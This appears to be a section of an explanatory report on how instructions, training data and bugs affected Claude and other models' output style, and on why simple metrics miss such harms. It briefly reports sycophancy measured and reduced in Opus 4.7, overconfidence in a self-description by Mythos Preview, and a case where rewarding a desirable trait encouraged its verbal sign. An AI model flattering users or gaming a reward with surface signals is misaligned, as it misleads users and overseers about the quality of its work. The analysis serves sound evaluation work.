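A coding agent uses the text between its steps partly to work out what to do next, so some of what looks like padding to a reader may be useful to the model. That may be why limiting this text affected the code. The limit was an instruction rather than training, and it harmed the quality of the work, so this case isn't displacement either. A test that measured only length would have missed the harm.

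Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, one of which was the word limits. Another reduced how long the model reasoned by default, and the third introduced a bug that deleted its earlier reasoning, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. A developer who treated "repetitive" as a complaint about style would have rewarded varied wording, which would not have fixed the bug. Anthropic says the reports were hard at first to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and that users helped it find the causes by posting specific, reproducible examples.

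In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of its o4-mini model intended to improve the length of responses, then withdrew it in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The company didn't explain how the flags were connected to the change in length.

A desirable change also seems to have spread beyond the setting it was trained in, as the goblins did. Anthropic added training data on relationship advice for Opus 4.7 and found half as much sycophancy in those conversations as with Opus 4.6. It reports that sycophancy also fell in other areas. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new data.

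### Reports on Claude's prose in 2026

Less flattery has not ended complaints about Claude's style. A blogger (slhck.info, June 2026) reported that when Claude revised a document, it put a table of changes at the top, before explaining the subject, and wrote much of the text as a refutation of claims the reader had never seen. The blogger calls the accompanying style "Claudish", with phrases such as "it does not survive contact with the source data", and thinks it sounds like an AI proving its reasoning instead of informing a reader.

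A list of phrases would catch some of this but not the misplaced table. A developer could ask someone who hadn't seen the earlier version to mark whatever made no sense in the revision. The person who requested the revision is a poor judge because they already know what changed.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations, gave a similar description of its own style. According to *Section 7*, an online summary of part of the model's system card, Anthropic showed the model internal staff discussions about it and asked it to describe its own behaviour. It described itself as less sycophantic than any earlier model but sometimes overconfident, with dense, technical prose. These observations are meant as illustrations, not evidence, and they don't show whether training against flattery made the model overconfident or the two changes happened to occur together.

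Another possible cause is the documents companies write to describe good behaviour. In a forum post, Hillebrandt argues that Anthropic's constitution for Claude has led to verbal tics and empty hedges, often related to honesty. This would resemble the goblin case, in which rewarding a desirable trait encouraged a verbal sign of it. Hillebrandt doesn't test this explanation. One way to do so would be to train two copies of a model, one with the document and one without, and count phrases such as "to be honest" in the output of each.

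Later in 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Every, a technology publication, reported that the model was easier to work with than Fable 5 and that it explained its work in plain language. It uses fewer stock phrases than earlier Claude models, but its prose is sometimes denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. Counting stock phrases would show the improvement but not the added density.
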